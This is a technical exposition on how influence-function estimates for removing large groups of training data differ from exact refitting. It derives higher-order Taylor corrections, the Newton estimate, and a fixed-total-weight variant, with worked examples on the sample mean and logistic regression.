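# Removing large groups of training data: how the effect on learned parameters departs from single-point influence

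## What removing a group means and what the single-point estimate predicts

Influence functions estimate how a fitted model would change if one of its training points carried slightly less weight. Extrapolating that estimate to zero weight predicts the result of refitting the model without the point, with no need to refit it. For a group of points, people usually add the estimates for its members. The sum is accurate for a few ordinary points in a large dataset, but it becomes less reliable as the group grows into a sizeable share of the data.

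The idea dates from the 1970s. Jaeckel (1972), in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, a Bell Laboratories memorandum, noted that omitting a data point is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and proposed removing only a small amount of weight and studying the limit as that amount shrinks to zero. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated essentially the same object as the first derivative of an estimator, viewed as a function of the whole data distribution. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, instead measured the exact effect of deleting one observation from a least-squares fit. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the derivative version into machine learning to trace a prediction back to the training points responsible for it.

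Many practical questions are about groups, though. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) mentions experimental batches, data sources that deserve credit, and crowdworkers who each wrote part of a dataset. Someone who asks a company to delete their data has probably left more than one record there, and *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) lists this kind of deletion ("machine unlearning") among the main uses of the method. Cross-validation also removes groups, because it tests a model on data held out from the fitting. With five folds, each refit leaves out 20% of the points.

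### The fit, the group and the refit

Take n training points. Each has a loss, a number that is large when the model with parameters θ does badly on that point. Fitting means finding the parameters θ̂ that minimise

F(θ) = (sum of the n losses at θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The last term is a ridge penalty. It pulls the parameters towards zero, more strongly for larger λ, and setting λ = 0 removes the penalty.

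The derivation needs first and second derivatives. A point's gradient is the vector of slopes of its loss, one slope per parameter. In logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no label, the gradient is the point's feature vector multiplied by the difference between the predicted probability and the true label (predicted minus true, where the label is 0 or 1). A point that the model predicts confidently and correctly therefore has a gradient near zero. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of F at θ̂. It measures how sharply the training loss curves upward as the parameters move away from θ̂ in a given direction.

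Removing a group means deleting a set S of k points, a fraction α = k/n of the data, and fitting the model again. The resulting change in the parameters is the actual effect. Often the quantity of interest is a target f(θ), a number computed from the parameters, such as the loss on a test point. The actual effect on the target is its value after the refit minus its value before.

How the penalty is treated matters more for groups than for single points. Koh, Ang and colleagues keep the whole penalty after the removal. Koh and Liang fold it into the individual losses, so removing a point also removes its share of the penalty. (In that version, dividing the kept losses by n or by n − k gives the same parameters, because rescaling an objective does not move its minimum, as *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) explains.) The choice hardly matters when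 one point in 50,000 is removed. When a quarter of the data is removed, the penalty stays at λ under Koh, Ang and colleagues' definition but falls to 0.75λ under Koh and Liang's, so the refitted models differ. The formulas below keep the whole penalty.

### Deriving the influence estimate

Let G(θ) be the summed loss of the group. We can remove the group gradually by lowering the weights of all its members together from one to zero. When each weight is 1 − t, the objective is F(θ) − tG(θ), and its minimiser is θ̂(t). As t goes from 0 to 1, θ̂(t) follows a curve, called the weight path, from the original fit to the refit without the group.

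At a minimum the gradient is zero, so at every t along the path

∇F(θ̂(t)) − t∇G(θ̂(t)) = 0.

Differentiate this with respect to t. The parameters depend on t, so the chain rule brings in second derivatives:

[∇²F(θ̂(t)) − t∇²G(θ̂(t))] · θ̂′(t) − ∇G(θ̂(t)) = 0.

At t = 0 the second matrix drops out and the bracket is just H. Write g for ∇G(θ̂), the sum of the group's gradients at the original fit. Then Hθ̂′(0) = g, and the initial velocity along the path is θ̂′(0) = H⁻¹g. The influence estimate assumes that the parameters keep this velocity all the way to t = 1:

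θ̂(1) − θ̂(0) ≈ H⁻¹g.

A second linear approximation turns this into a prediction for the target, ∇f(θ̂)ᵀH⁻¹g. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) sets out both steps in full. *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2020) derives the first step for arbitrary changes of weight, and for estimators that solve a system of equations rather than minimise an objective.

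The argument requires the losses to have continuous second derivatives, θ̂ to be an actual minimum, and H to be invertible. Under those conditions, the implicit function theorem guarantees a smooth path near t = 0, but not all the way to t = 1, where the prediction applies.

Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as a measure of the "resistance" of the other training points. If a point's gradient lies in a direction where the rest of the data varies little, moving the parameters that way raises the loss on the other points only slightly, and the predicted change is large. To test the predictions for single points, they fitted a logistic regression to 55,000 images of handwritten digits, took the 500 training images with the largest predicted influence on one misclassified test image, and refitted without each in turn, removing about 0.002% of the data each time. Predicted and actual changes in the test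 loss matched closely.

The gradient of the full objective is zero at θ̂, so removing the group leaves an objective whose gradient there is −g. The minimum of that objective lies in a direction in which the group's own loss rises, which is why H⁻¹g carries a plus sign for removal. Koh and Liang define influence by adding weight, which gives a minus sign, and then multiply by −1/n to get a removal (the 1/n appears because they average the losses, whereas F sums them). Under the removal convention, a positive effect on a test loss means that removing the points raises the loss, so the points were helping. *Under the Influence* (2026) uses the same sign convention but drops the factor 1/n. This doesn't change the ranking of points, but the scores are no longer predicted changes, and their sum over a group is n times too large.

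### Why the estimate adds up and the refit does not

The group enters H⁻¹g only through g, which is a sum over its members, so the estimate for the group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) write in *Groups Don't Move as One* that "the same inverse-curvature matrix acts on every member gradient".

A large part of the method's appeal is that it takes little computation to make a prediction for a new group. Giordano and colleagues point out that factorising H, the slow step, happens only once, and that each new set of weights then takes about as much computation as one matrix-vector multiplication. A fixed target takes even less, because once the n scores, one per training point, are computed and stored, the prediction for any group is the sum of its members' scores. This doesn't work for one common target, the group's own loss. The prediction is then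 gᵀH⁻¹g, which contains products between different members' gradients, so each new group needs a new calculation.

Heo and colleagues say that additivity comes from the first-order approximation and does not hold for exact retraining. In the derivation, H is computed on the full dataset at the original fit, however many points are removed. When the model is actually retrained, removing one point changes the effect of removing the next.

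Suppose that one coefficient θ in a linear model depends on only two identical training points, each with loss ½(1 − θ)². With λ = 0.1, the fitted coefficient is 2/2.1, or 0.952. Refitting without one of the points lowers it to 1/1.1, or 0.909, a change of −0.043, because the other point still pulls the coefficient toward 1. Refitting without both lowers it to zero, a change of −0.952. The two exact single-point effects add up to −0.087, less than a tenth of the change from removing both, and the influence estimate for the pair is smaller still, at −0.045.

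Heo and colleagues use near-duplicates to make a seemingly opposite criticism, that additive scores exaggerate a group's effect. Their example adds data. The second copy contributes little once the first is in, so the sum counts the same contribution twice. In removal, taking out a copy has little effect while another remains, so the sum is too small.

Choi and colleagues note that a summed prediction near zero may come from a group of uniformly unimportant points or from large contributions that cancel. If the group's gradients sum to zero, then g = 0 and the original parameters are already at the minimum for the kept points. In a strictly convex problem (one whose objective curves upward in every direction), the refit then does not move the parameters, so the prediction of no change is exactly right. If the contributions cancel only in their effect on one target, the parameters still move,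 and the refit can shift that target even though the linear estimate of its change is zero.

### The sample mean

The simplest fitted model is an average. If each number x has a loss of ½(θ − x)² and there is no penalty, the sample mean θ̂ minimises the total loss. The gradient of each point's loss at θ̂ is θ̂ − x. Each of the n points contributes a second derivative of 1, so the Hessian of the total loss is n.

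If the removed group's mean lies D above the overall mean, its gradients sum to −kD, and the influence estimate is −kD/n = −αD. The remaining n − k points have deviations from the original mean that sum to −kD, so the mean actually shifts by −kD/(n − k) = −αD/(1 − α). The estimate has the right sign, but it divides by n instead of n − k, which makes it too small by exactly a fraction α of the actual effect.

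| Removed fraction α | Size of the influence estimate | Size of the actual effect | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 D | 0.0101 D | 1% |
| 0.10 | 0.100 D | 0.111 D | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.250 D | 0.333 D | 25% |
| 0.50 | 0.500 D | 1.000 D | 50% |

The absolute error grows faster than the group. If D is unchanged, enlarging the group from 1% to 25% of the data, a 25-fold increase, multiplies the error by 825.

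For example, if 75 of 100 ratings average 10 and the other 25, all from one annotator, average 14, the overall mean is 11 and D = 3. Dropping the annotator lowers the mean to 10, a change of −1, but the influence estimate is −0.75. Along the weight path, the mean falls at a rate of 0.75 per unit of t at the start and 1.33 at the end, because each bit of weight removed is a larger share of what remains. The estimate understates the change because it uses the starting rate throughout.

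Summing the exact changes from leave-one-out refits is barely more accurate than summing the derivative-based estimates. Removing a single rating changes the mean by that rating's distance from 11, divided by 99, and these changes sum to −0.758 over the annotator's 25 ratings. This recovers about 3% of the missing 0.25. Almost all of the error comes from treating a joint removal as a collection of separate ones.

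The relative error doesn't depend on n if the group is a fixed fraction of the data. Removing a quarter of the data gives an error of 25% whether n is a hundred or a hundred million. The error approaches zero as n grows only if the number of removed points stays fixed, because α then shrinks. Picking the group at random doesn't reduce the relative error either. A random group usually has a small D, so the estimate, the actual effect and the gap between them are all small, but the ratio of the estimate to the actual effect is the same.

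The rule that the relative error equals α holds only for the mean, where every point contributes the same curvature. In least-squares regression, Cook's formula gives the exact effect of deleting point i as the influence estimate divided by 1 − v, where v, the point's leverage, measures how strongly that point pulls the fitted line towards itself. For the mean, v is 1/n for every point. In one of Cook's examples, a regression of US employment on six economic variables for 1947 to 1962, the most influential year is 1951, for which Cook tabulates v/(1 − v) as 1.60. This makes v about 0.62, so the influence estimate would miss about 62% of the effect of deleting that one observation out of sixteen.

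The error therefore depends on more than the group's size. This raises the questions of which terms the straight-line extrapolation leaves out, which of them is largest when the group is a constant fraction of the data, and when a series of correction terms exists at all. Such a series can fail to exist even in small convex problems. If λ = 0 in the example of the two identical points, removing both leaves no data to determine the coefficient. Every value then fits equally well, so there is no single refitted model for a series to approach.

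## The Taylor series for a whole group, term by term

The influence estimate is the first term of a Taylor series in t, the share of its weight that the group has lost. The later terms describe how the weight path speeds up, slows down or bends after it leaves the original fit, and a straight-line extrapolation leaves all of them out. At t = 1 the series reads

θ̂(1) − θ̂(0) = θ̂′(0) + θ̂″(0)/2! + θ̂‴(0)/3! + …

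where 2! = 2, 3! = 6 and so on. The order-j estimate stops after j terms, so the order-1 estimate is the influence estimate.

*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) shows how to compute every term of the series. The method covers any change of weights, including the random reweightings of the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by refitting a model to resampled data. Removing a group means lowering k weights from one to zero. The series needs a path that stays smooth up to t = 1, which Giordano and colleagues guarantee by assuming the losses have enough smoothness and curvature.

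### Differentiating the optimality condition again

The influence estimate came from differentiating the condition for a minimum once, which gave

[∇²F(θ̂(t)) − t∇²G(θ̂(t))] · θ̂′(t) = ∇G(θ̂(t)),

where F is the full training objective and G is the summed loss of the group. Differentiating again means accounting for everything here that depends on t. The velocity θ̂′ changes. The Hessians in the bracket change because the parameters move, and the bracket also contains t itself. On the right, the group's gradient changes because the parameters move. The product rule gives one term for each:

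[∇²F − t∇²G] · θ̂″ + [∇³F − t∇³G][θ̂′, θ̂′] − ∇²G · θ̂′ = ∇²G · θ̂′.

At t = 0 this becomes much shorter. Write v for the influence estimate H⁻¹g, C for the group's own Hessian ∇²G(θ̂), and T for the third derivative ∇³F(θ̂). Then Hθ̂″(0) = 2Cv − T[v, v], and so

θ̂″(0) = H⁻¹(2Cv − T[v, v]).

T is a three-dimensional array with one number for every triple of parameters. Multiplying it by v once gives a matrix, the rate at which the Hessian changes as the parameters move along v. Multiplying by v again gives the vector T[v, v]. Because the ridge penalty is quadratic, it adds nothing to T, and T is the sum of the third derivatives of all n losses.

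The factor 2 in front of Cv has two separate causes. Taking weight off the group flattens the training loss, so the same force moves the parameters further. The force also grows, because the slope of the group's loss gets steeper as the parameters move away from the group. These two effects are equal at t = 0, and the factor ½ in the Taylor series cancels the 2. The order-2 estimate is therefore

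v + H⁻¹Cv − ½H⁻¹T[v, v].

### Higher orders and the single factorisation

A third round of differentiation gives

θ̂‴(0) = H⁻¹(3Cθ̂″(0) + 3∇³G[v, v] − 3T[v, θ̂″(0)] − ∇⁴F[v, v, v]).

The formula is longer, but everything inside the brackets is either a derivative of the losses at the original fit or a path derivative from an earlier round. Giordano and colleagues prove that this holds at every order. The newest path derivative comes only from differentiating the newest one from the round before, so it appears exactly once, with the same bracket in front of it, which is always H at t = 0.

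Each of the other terms at order j contains a derivative of F or G multiplied by lower path derivatives. The orders of those path derivatives add up to j in the F terms and to j − 1 in the G terms, where one of the j differentiations is applied to the factor t. This gives two distinct terms at order 2, four at order 3, seven at order 4 and eleven at order 5.

Each order of the series requires solving Hx = b with the same matrix H and a new b, so H needs to be factorised only once. For a D × D matrix, the factorisation takes on the order of D³ operations, and each solve then takes on the order of D². With 1,000 parameters, that's roughly a billion operations for the factorisation and a million for each solve.

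With 1,000 parameters, the higher-derivative arrays T and ∇⁴F have a billion and a trillion entries, respectively. However, the formulas only require the products of these arrays with particular vectors. Giordano and colleagues compute those products directly with forward-mode automatic differentiation, which differentiates a function in one chosen direction without storing the full array.

For logistic regression the products are short enough to write by hand. Rubinstein and Hopkins write its Hessian as the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over the points, where x is a point's feature vector and p the model's predicted probability for it. It follows that

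- Cv is the sum of p(1 − p)(xᵀv)x over the k removed points;
- T[v, v] is the sum of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)(xᵀv)²x over all n points.

Each takes one pass through the relevant points and no more memory than a gradient. But v differs for every group, so every new group needs its own passes, and a stored list of n scores, one per training point, is no longer enough.

Similar series existed earlier for single points. *Model Selection in Kernel Based Regression using the Influence Function* (Debruyne, Hubert and Suykens, 2008) derives the second-order term for removing one observation from a kernel regression, which predicts from weighted similarities to the training points. The paper notes that the number of terms grows quickly when all the derivatives of the loss are included. *JAWS* (2022), a method for putting error margins on predictions when new data differ from the training data, uses the series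 of Giordano and colleagues to approximate leave-one-out models.

In 2019 there was little evidence of how well the series works for large groups, because Giordano and colleagues left numerical experiments for future work. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) tested a second-order correction on groups, but that correction comes from a different expansion.

### Three sources of second-order error

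A target f(θ), such as the loss on a test point, may itself be nonlinear in θ, which adds another source of error. Expanding f(θ̂(t)) to second order and setting t = 1 gives the influence estimate ∇fᵀv plus three corrections.

| Source | Correction to the predicted change in f | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own curvature | ∇fᵀH⁻¹Cv | the group's losses have no curvature along v |
| The third derivative of the loss | −½∇fᵀH⁻¹T[v, v] | the loss is quadratic |
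| The curvature of the target | ½vᵀ∇²f v | the target is linear in the parameters |

The influence estimate needs a correction for the group's own curvature because it divides by the Hessian of the full training loss. Removing the group also removes its contribution to that Hessian. The remaining loss is flatter, so the parameters usually move further than predicted.

This correction is also the first term in which members of the group interact. C and g are both sums over members, so H⁻¹Cv is a sum over all ordered pairs (i, j) of members, with the curvature of member i multiplying the influence of member j. A group of 25 has 625 such pairs, and only 25 of them match a point with itself.

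In the earlier example, one annotator's 25 ratings averaged 3 points above the overall mean of 100 ratings. All the pairs together contribute −0.1875, of which the self-pairs contribute only −0.0075. Adding up the effects of exact leave-one-out refits recovered so little of the missing effect because, at this order, those refits include only the self-pairs.

The third-derivative correction accounts for changes in curvature as the parameters move. The parameters move further than a fixed Hessian predicts if the curvature of the training loss decreases along v, and less far if it increases. In logistic regression, a point contributes curvature in proportion to p(1 − p), which peaks at ¼ when p = ½ and approaches zero as the model becomes certain. A removal that pushes the model towards confident predictions therefore tends to have a larger effect than the fixed Hessian implies, while one that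 pushes it towards uncertainty tends to have a smaller effect. The sum in T[v, v] runs over the whole dataset, so the correction can be large even when the removed points contribute little curvature.

The last source of error is the target's curvature, which is lost when f is replaced by a linear approximation. This error is unrelated to how the model is fitted. If f is a test loss that curves upward, it is always higher than its linear prediction for the same change in the parameters. Calculating f directly at the predicted parameters avoids this error, but the result is no longer a sum of scores.

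### Squared loss: the series in closed form

With squared loss, the third and all higher derivatives are zero, and C is the same at every θ. Only one term survives at each order:

θ̂⁽ʲ⁺¹⁾(0) = (j + 1) · H⁻¹C · θ̂⁽ʲ⁾(0).

Debruyne and colleagues found a recursion of this kind for a single observation. Dividing by the factorials removes the factor j + 1, so each term of the Taylor series is the previous term multiplied by M = H⁻¹C. The series is then v + Mv + M²v + M³v + …, a matrix version of 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x), and it adds up to

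(I − M)⁻¹v = (H − C)⁻¹g.

The sum looks just like the influence estimate, except that the Hessian no longer includes the group.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved the same correspondence for ordinary least squares, where stopping the Taylor series at order j is equivalent to stopping the matrix series at power j − 1. Their closed form for the exact effect replaces M with a k × k matrix that has one row and column per removed point. Its diagonal entries are the points' leverages, and its off-diagonal entries, called cross-leverages, measure how much the fitted value at one removed point depends on the label of another. For a group of 50 in a regression with 2,000 coefficients, the extra work after factorising H is solving a 50 × 50 system.

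For squared loss, the order-j estimate is what the influence formula gives if the group's gradients are recalculated at the parameters that order j − 1 predicts. In the annotator example, the 25 ratings average 3 points above the original mean of 11, and the influence estimate lowers the mean by 0.75, to 10.25. The same ratings average 3.75 above 10.25, so the second-order estimate lowers the original mean by 0.9375, to 10.0625. The gap is then 3.9375, and the third-order estimate lowers the original mean by 0.984. The gap converges to 4 and the change to −1, which is the exact result of dropping the annotator.

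For any sample mean, M is just the removed fraction α. The exact change is the influence estimate times 1 + α + α² + …, and order j leaves a relative error of αʲ:

| Removed fraction α | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% |

For a fixed α, only adding higher orders improves these figures, and each added order helps less when α is larger. Getting the relative error below 1% takes four orders when a quarter of the data is removed and seven when half is removed.

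In models with several parameters, α is replaced by the curvature share, the fraction of the full Hessian in a given direction of parameter space that comes from the group. Each eigenvalue s of M is the curvature share along its eigenvector, and stopping the series at order j leaves a relative error of sʲ in that component of the parameter change. The series converges for any group whose shares are all below 1, which means that the kept points and the penalty together supply some curvature in every direction.

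A small group can still have a share near 1. In the earlier example of a coefficient that depended on only two identical points, with a penalty of 0.1, the pair supplies 2 of the 2.1 units of curvature, however many other points the dataset contains. The share is 20/21, so the influence estimate misses 95% of the effect of removing both. The series converges to the true effect but takes 95 orders to come within 1% of it, so refitting the model is far easier.

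For a single point, Debruyne and colleagues calculate a few terms and treat the rest as a geometric series whose ratio is the point's leverage, which is always below 1 in their model. This shortcut works because removing one point involves only one ratio. A group generally has several curvature shares, so no single ratio fits the remaining terms.

### The Newton estimate

Newton's method minimises a function by replacing it with a quadratic that has the same gradient and Hessian at the current point, and then jumping to the minimum of that quadratic. Suppose we take one such step on the loss of the kept points, including the penalty, starting from the original fit. The gradient there is −g and the Hessian is H − C, so the step is

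(H − C)⁻¹g.

This is the Newton estimate. For squared loss, it equals the summed series and is exact, because the loss is quadratic, so one Newton step reaches the true minimum.

For other losses, the Newton estimate uses the right group of points but keeps their curvature at its starting value. Koh and colleagues prove that its error involves only third and higher derivatives of the loss. The target's curvature causes no error here because they calculate the target directly at the predicted parameters. The Newton estimate includes the Taylor terms v, Mv, M²v and all higher powers of M applied to v, but omits every term containing T, ∇³G, ∇⁴F or anything higher.

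The order-2 estimate includes −½H⁻¹T[v, v], which the Newton estimate lacks, but stops at the first power of M. Either estimate can therefore be closer to the refit, depending on whether the later powers of M or the changing curvature matters more for the group.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, credit Pregibon with noticing in 1981 that the Newton estimate was remarkably accurate for leaving single points out of logistic regression. They also describe its drawbacks for groups, where each new group requires a new Hessian inversion and the predictions no longer add up across members. The Taylor series avoids the new inversion. Each multiplication by M takes one pass over the group and one solve with the existing factorisation, so with squared loss a few orders can approximate the Newton estimate with little computation, provided that no curvature share is close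 to 1.

Koh and colleagues split the error of the influence estimate into two parts at the Newton estimate. The gap between the refit and the Newton estimate comes from the third and higher derivatives of the loss. The gap between the Newton and influence estimates comes from the group's own curvature, summed over all powers of M, and the curvature of the target. Some Newton estimates leave out the target's curvature. For example, *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026), which estimates how easily an attacker could tell whether a given record was in the training data, combines a Newton step with a linear approximation of that record's loss. Its predicted change in the record's loss is therefore approximate even for a model with squared loss.

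### Logistic regression with only an intercept

The smallest example with a non-quadratic loss is a logistic regression with no features. It has a single parameter θ, the log-odds of a positive label, and predicts the same probability p of a positive label for every point. If the data contain 500 positive and 500 negative labels and there is no penalty, the fit is θ̂ = log(500/500) = 0, with p = ½.

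Removing a share r of the positives leaves 500(1 − r) positives and 500 negatives, so refitting changes the parameter by log(1 − r). Each removed positive has gradient p − 1 = −½, so the group's gradient is g = −250r. Every point has curvature ¼, so H = 250, and the influence estimate is −250r/250 = −r. The group's curvature is C = 500r/4 = 125r, a share r/2 of the total, so the Newton estimate is −r/(1 − r/2).

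The whole weight path is available too. At time t the positives have a total weight of 500(1 − rt), so

θ̂(t) = log(1 − rt) = −rt − (rt)²/2 − (rt)³/3 − …

| Share r of positives removed | Fraction α of all data | Order 1 (influence) | Order 2 | Order 3 | Newton | Refit | Orders needed to come within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.100 | −0.105 | −0.105 | −0.105 | −0.105 | 2 |
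| 0.25 | 0.125 | −0.250 | −0.281 | −0.286 | −0.286 | −0.288 | 3 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.500 | −0.625 | −0.667 | −0.667 | −0.693 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 0.45 | −0.900 | −1.305 | −1.548 | −1.636 | −2.303 | 24 |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | −0.990 | −1.480 | −1.803 | −1.960 | −4.605 | 203 |

When half of the positives are removed, the influence estimate misses 28% of the change. Adding the second- and third-order terms reduces this to 4%. When 90% are removed, the influence estimate misses 61% of the change, and the third-order estimate still misses a third.

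At p = ½ the factor 1 − 2p is zero, so T = 0 and the whole second-order term, −r²/2, comes from the group's own curvature. The third-order term is −r³/3. Own curvature contributes −r³/4 of this, by multiplying the influence estimate by r/2 twice, and the fourth derivative of the loss contributes the other −r³/12. The Newton estimate includes the −r³/4 but not the −r³/12, and it also includes the own-curvature part of every later order. The order-3 estimate is therefore more accurate for r below 0.5, the two estimates are equal at exactly 0.5, and the Newton estimate is more accurate above it.

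The second term of the series is r/2 times the first, the third is 2r/3 times the second, and the ratio keeps rising towards r. At r = 0.5, each term is less than half the previous one. At r = 0.9, later terms are each almost 0.9 times the previous one, so dozens of them matter. Convergence slows as r grows because log(1 − rt) becomes infinite at t = 1/r, and a power series around t = 0 converges only for t closer to zero than that. This point is at t = 2 when r = 0.5 and at t = 1.11 when r = 0.9, while the removal ends at t = 1. At r = 1 the point coincides with the end of the removal, and the series becomes −1 − ½ − ⅓ − …, which diverges to minus infinity. No finite θ minimises the loss in that case, because only negative labels are left and the loss keeps falling as θ goes to minus infinity.

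The group's curvature share at the original fit is a poor predictor of this. At r = 0.9 the share is 0.45, which with squared loss would leave an error of 9% after three orders, compared with 33% here. The error is larger here because the curvature changes between the original fit and the refit. At the original fit, the 550 kept points have a total curvature of 137.5. At the refit, p has fallen to 1/11 and their curvature to 45.5. The Newton step uses the starting value throughout, which is three times too large by the refit, so the step is too short.

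When the effect is measured on a test loss, the second-order term also includes the curvature of that loss. With r = 0.5, the loss on a test point with a positive label rises by 0.405 after the refit, and the influence estimate is 0.25. At second order, the group's own curvature adds 0.0625 and the curvature of the test loss adds another 0.031, which gives 0.344. For a test point with a negative label, the loss falls by 0.288, and the influence estimate is −0.25. The correction from the group's curvature is −0.0625, but the correction from the test loss is still +0.031, because the test loss curves upward for either label. These corrections partly cancel, so the influence estimate is much closer for the negative test point than for the positive one, even though both estimates rest on the same error in θ.

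The balanced classes make the Newton estimate look better than it is. Suppose instead that the data contain 900 positives and 100 negatives, so that p = 0.9, and remove a share r of the positives as before. The refit still changes θ by log(1 − r), the influence estimate is still −r, and every order of the Taylor series gives the same number as in the table. But the second-order term, −0.5r², is now the sum of −0.9r² from the group's own curvature and +0.4r² from the third derivative of the loss.

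The Newton estimate includes only the part from the removed points' own curvature, which gives −r/(1 − 0.9r). With half of the positives removed, the Newton estimate is −0.909, the influence estimate is −0.5, and the true change from refitting is −0.693. The Newton estimate therefore overshoots by slightly more than the influence estimate falls short. At r = 0.9 the Newton estimate is −4.74, about twice the true change of −2.303. It overshoots because the removal moves the model from confident predictions towards uncertain ones, which raises the curvature of the kept points, while the Newton step uses their lower starting curvature.

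These are extreme removals from a one-parameter model, and Koh and colleagues found the Newton estimate close to the refit on most of the real datasets they tried. Still, correcting only for the group's curvature can make a prediction worse.

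## Removal with the total weight held fixed

On the ordinary weight path, the total weight of the data falls as the group is removed. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, used a path on which the kept points gain the weight that the group loses. They reasoned that the training loss is an average over the data, so the weights should always add up to the same total. The paper appeared at ICML in 2020 as *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*.

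When each group member has weight 1 − t, each kept point has weight 1 + tα/(1 − α). Removing 25 of 100 ratings raises the weight of each remaining rating from 1 to 1.33, and the total stays at 100.

Without a penalty, both paths end at the same refitted model, because at t = 1 all the kept points have weight 1/(1 − α), and multiplying the whole objective by a constant does not move its minimum. With a ridge penalty, the endpoints differ. Multiplying the kept losses by 1/(1 − α) while holding λ fixed gives the same model as leaving the losses alone and reducing the penalty to (1 − α)λ. This is the refit under Koh and Liang's convention, in which removing a point also removes its share of the penalty. The formulas below set λ = 0.

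The two paths pass through the same parameter values, because only the ratio of the group's weight to the kept points' weight matters, but they do so at different rates. With α = 0.25, a group member on the new path has 43% of a kept point's weight at t = ½, compared with 50% on the ordinary path. A Taylor series uses the derivatives at t = 0, so this difference in rate is enough to change every term.

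### Deriving the first two terms

In terms of the full loss F and the group's loss G, the objective on the new path is

(1 + tα/(1 − α)) · F(θ) − (t/(1 − α)) · G(θ).

Basu and colleagues write the minimiser as a power series, θ̂ + tu₁ + t²u₂ + …, substitute it into the condition that the gradient is zero, and match powers of t. The terms in t give

Hu₁ + (α/(1 − α)) · ∇F(θ̂) = g/(1 − α).

The gradient of F is zero at θ̂, so u₁ = H⁻¹g/(1 − α) = v/(1 − α). This is the ordinary influence estimate v, enlarged by a factor that depends only on the group's size. The terms in t² give

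Hu₂ + ½T[u₁, u₁] + (α/(1 − α)) · Hu₁ = Cu₁/(1 − α),

where C is the group's Hessian and T the third derivative of F, as before. Solving for u₂, with M = H⁻¹C, gives

u₂ = (Mv − αv − ½H⁻¹T[v, v]) / (1 − α)².

Basu and colleagues assume that the third derivative is small and drop the T term. Their estimate for a removal is then

u₁ + u₂ = ((1 − 2α)v + Mv) / (1 − α)².

The predicted change in test loss is the estimated parameter change multiplied by the gradient of the test loss. The estimate therefore includes the group's own curvature but omits the third derivative of the training loss and the curvature of the test loss.

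The coefficient of v behaves oddly as the group grows:

| Removed fraction α | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.11v | 0.99v + 1.23Mv |
| 0.25 | 1.33v | 0.89v + 1.78Mv |
| 0.50 | 2v | 4Mv |
| 0.60 | 2.5v | −1.25v + 6.25Mv |

The additive part vanishes at α = 0.5 and is negative above that. The negative sign is not an error in itself, because if the group has exactly its proportional share of the curvature, then Mv = αv and the last row adds up to −1.25v + 3.75v = 2.5v, the same as the first-order estimate. But for α above 0.5, the Mv term has to outweigh an additive part that has the wrong sign, and it can be too small to do so in directions where the group has little curvature.

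The second-order estimate requires solving one more linear system with the Hessian than the first-order estimate does. Basu and colleagues solved these systems by conjugate gradients, an iterative method that never forms the inverse Hessian. For groups of up to 20% of MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, the first-order estimate took 16.7 seconds on average and the second-order estimate took 28.2 seconds.

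Giordano and colleagues' method accepts any change of weights, so it gives this same series, including the T term, when the weights end at 0 for the group and 1/(1 − α) for every other point. Basu and colleagues present their terms as different from Giordano and colleagues', partly because of the fixed total, but the difference is smaller than that suggests.

### Which sign belongs to a removal

The paper writes p for the removed fraction and ε for the increase in weight, so ε = −t. Group members have weight 1 + ε, and removal corresponds to ε = −1. The first-order coefficient is θ⁽¹⁾ = −u₁ and the second-order coefficient is θ⁽²⁾ = u₂. Setting ε = −1 reverses the sign of the first-order term but not the second-order term, because ε² = 1, so the removal estimate is −θ⁽¹⁾ + θ⁽²⁾.

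The paper's Theorem 1 instead defines the second-order influence as θ⁽¹⁾ + θ⁽²⁾. This is the prediction for ε = +1, where the group's weight doubles. A later formula in the paper does have the signs for removal, and the coefficient (1 − 2p)/(1 − p)² comes from it. That formula splits the estimate into an additive part and a pairwise part so that it can be used to search for influential groups.

Implementing the theorem as printed and then flipping the sign of the result, as one would with a first-order influence, gives u₁ − u₂. Suppose the loss is quadratic and the removed group is a quarter of the data but supplies half of the curvature in some direction. The true change in that direction is 2v. The first-order estimate is 1.33v, and adding u₂ improves it to 1.78v. Subtracting u₂ gives 0.89v, which is worse than the plain influence estimate. Under squared loss, u₂ is zero for a group with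 its proportional share of the curvature, so the error has no effect there and a test on random groups could easily miss it.

The paper also describes the second-order term as a second derivative with respect to ε, but its formula is half that derivative, which is the correct coefficient for the series.

### Where fixing the total helps

For the sample mean, the first-order term is exact. The mean is a weighted sum divided by the total weight, so it is linear in the weights when the total is fixed. In the annotator example, dividing the influence estimate of −0.75 by 1 − α = 0.75 gives the true change, −1.

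The same holds for any squared-loss model in which the group's average Hessian equals that of the full data, so that C = αH. The Hessian of the objective on the new path is

H + t(αH − C)/(1 − α),

and when C = αH it stays at H all the way to t = 1. The kept points replace the departing curvature exactly, so the parameters move in a straight line at constant speed. On the ordinary path the Hessian shrinks to (1 − α)H, and the series needs infinitely many terms to make up for it.

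A large random group nearly meets this condition if it has many more points than the model has parameters. For squared loss, dividing the summed influence scores by 1 − α then removes most of the error.

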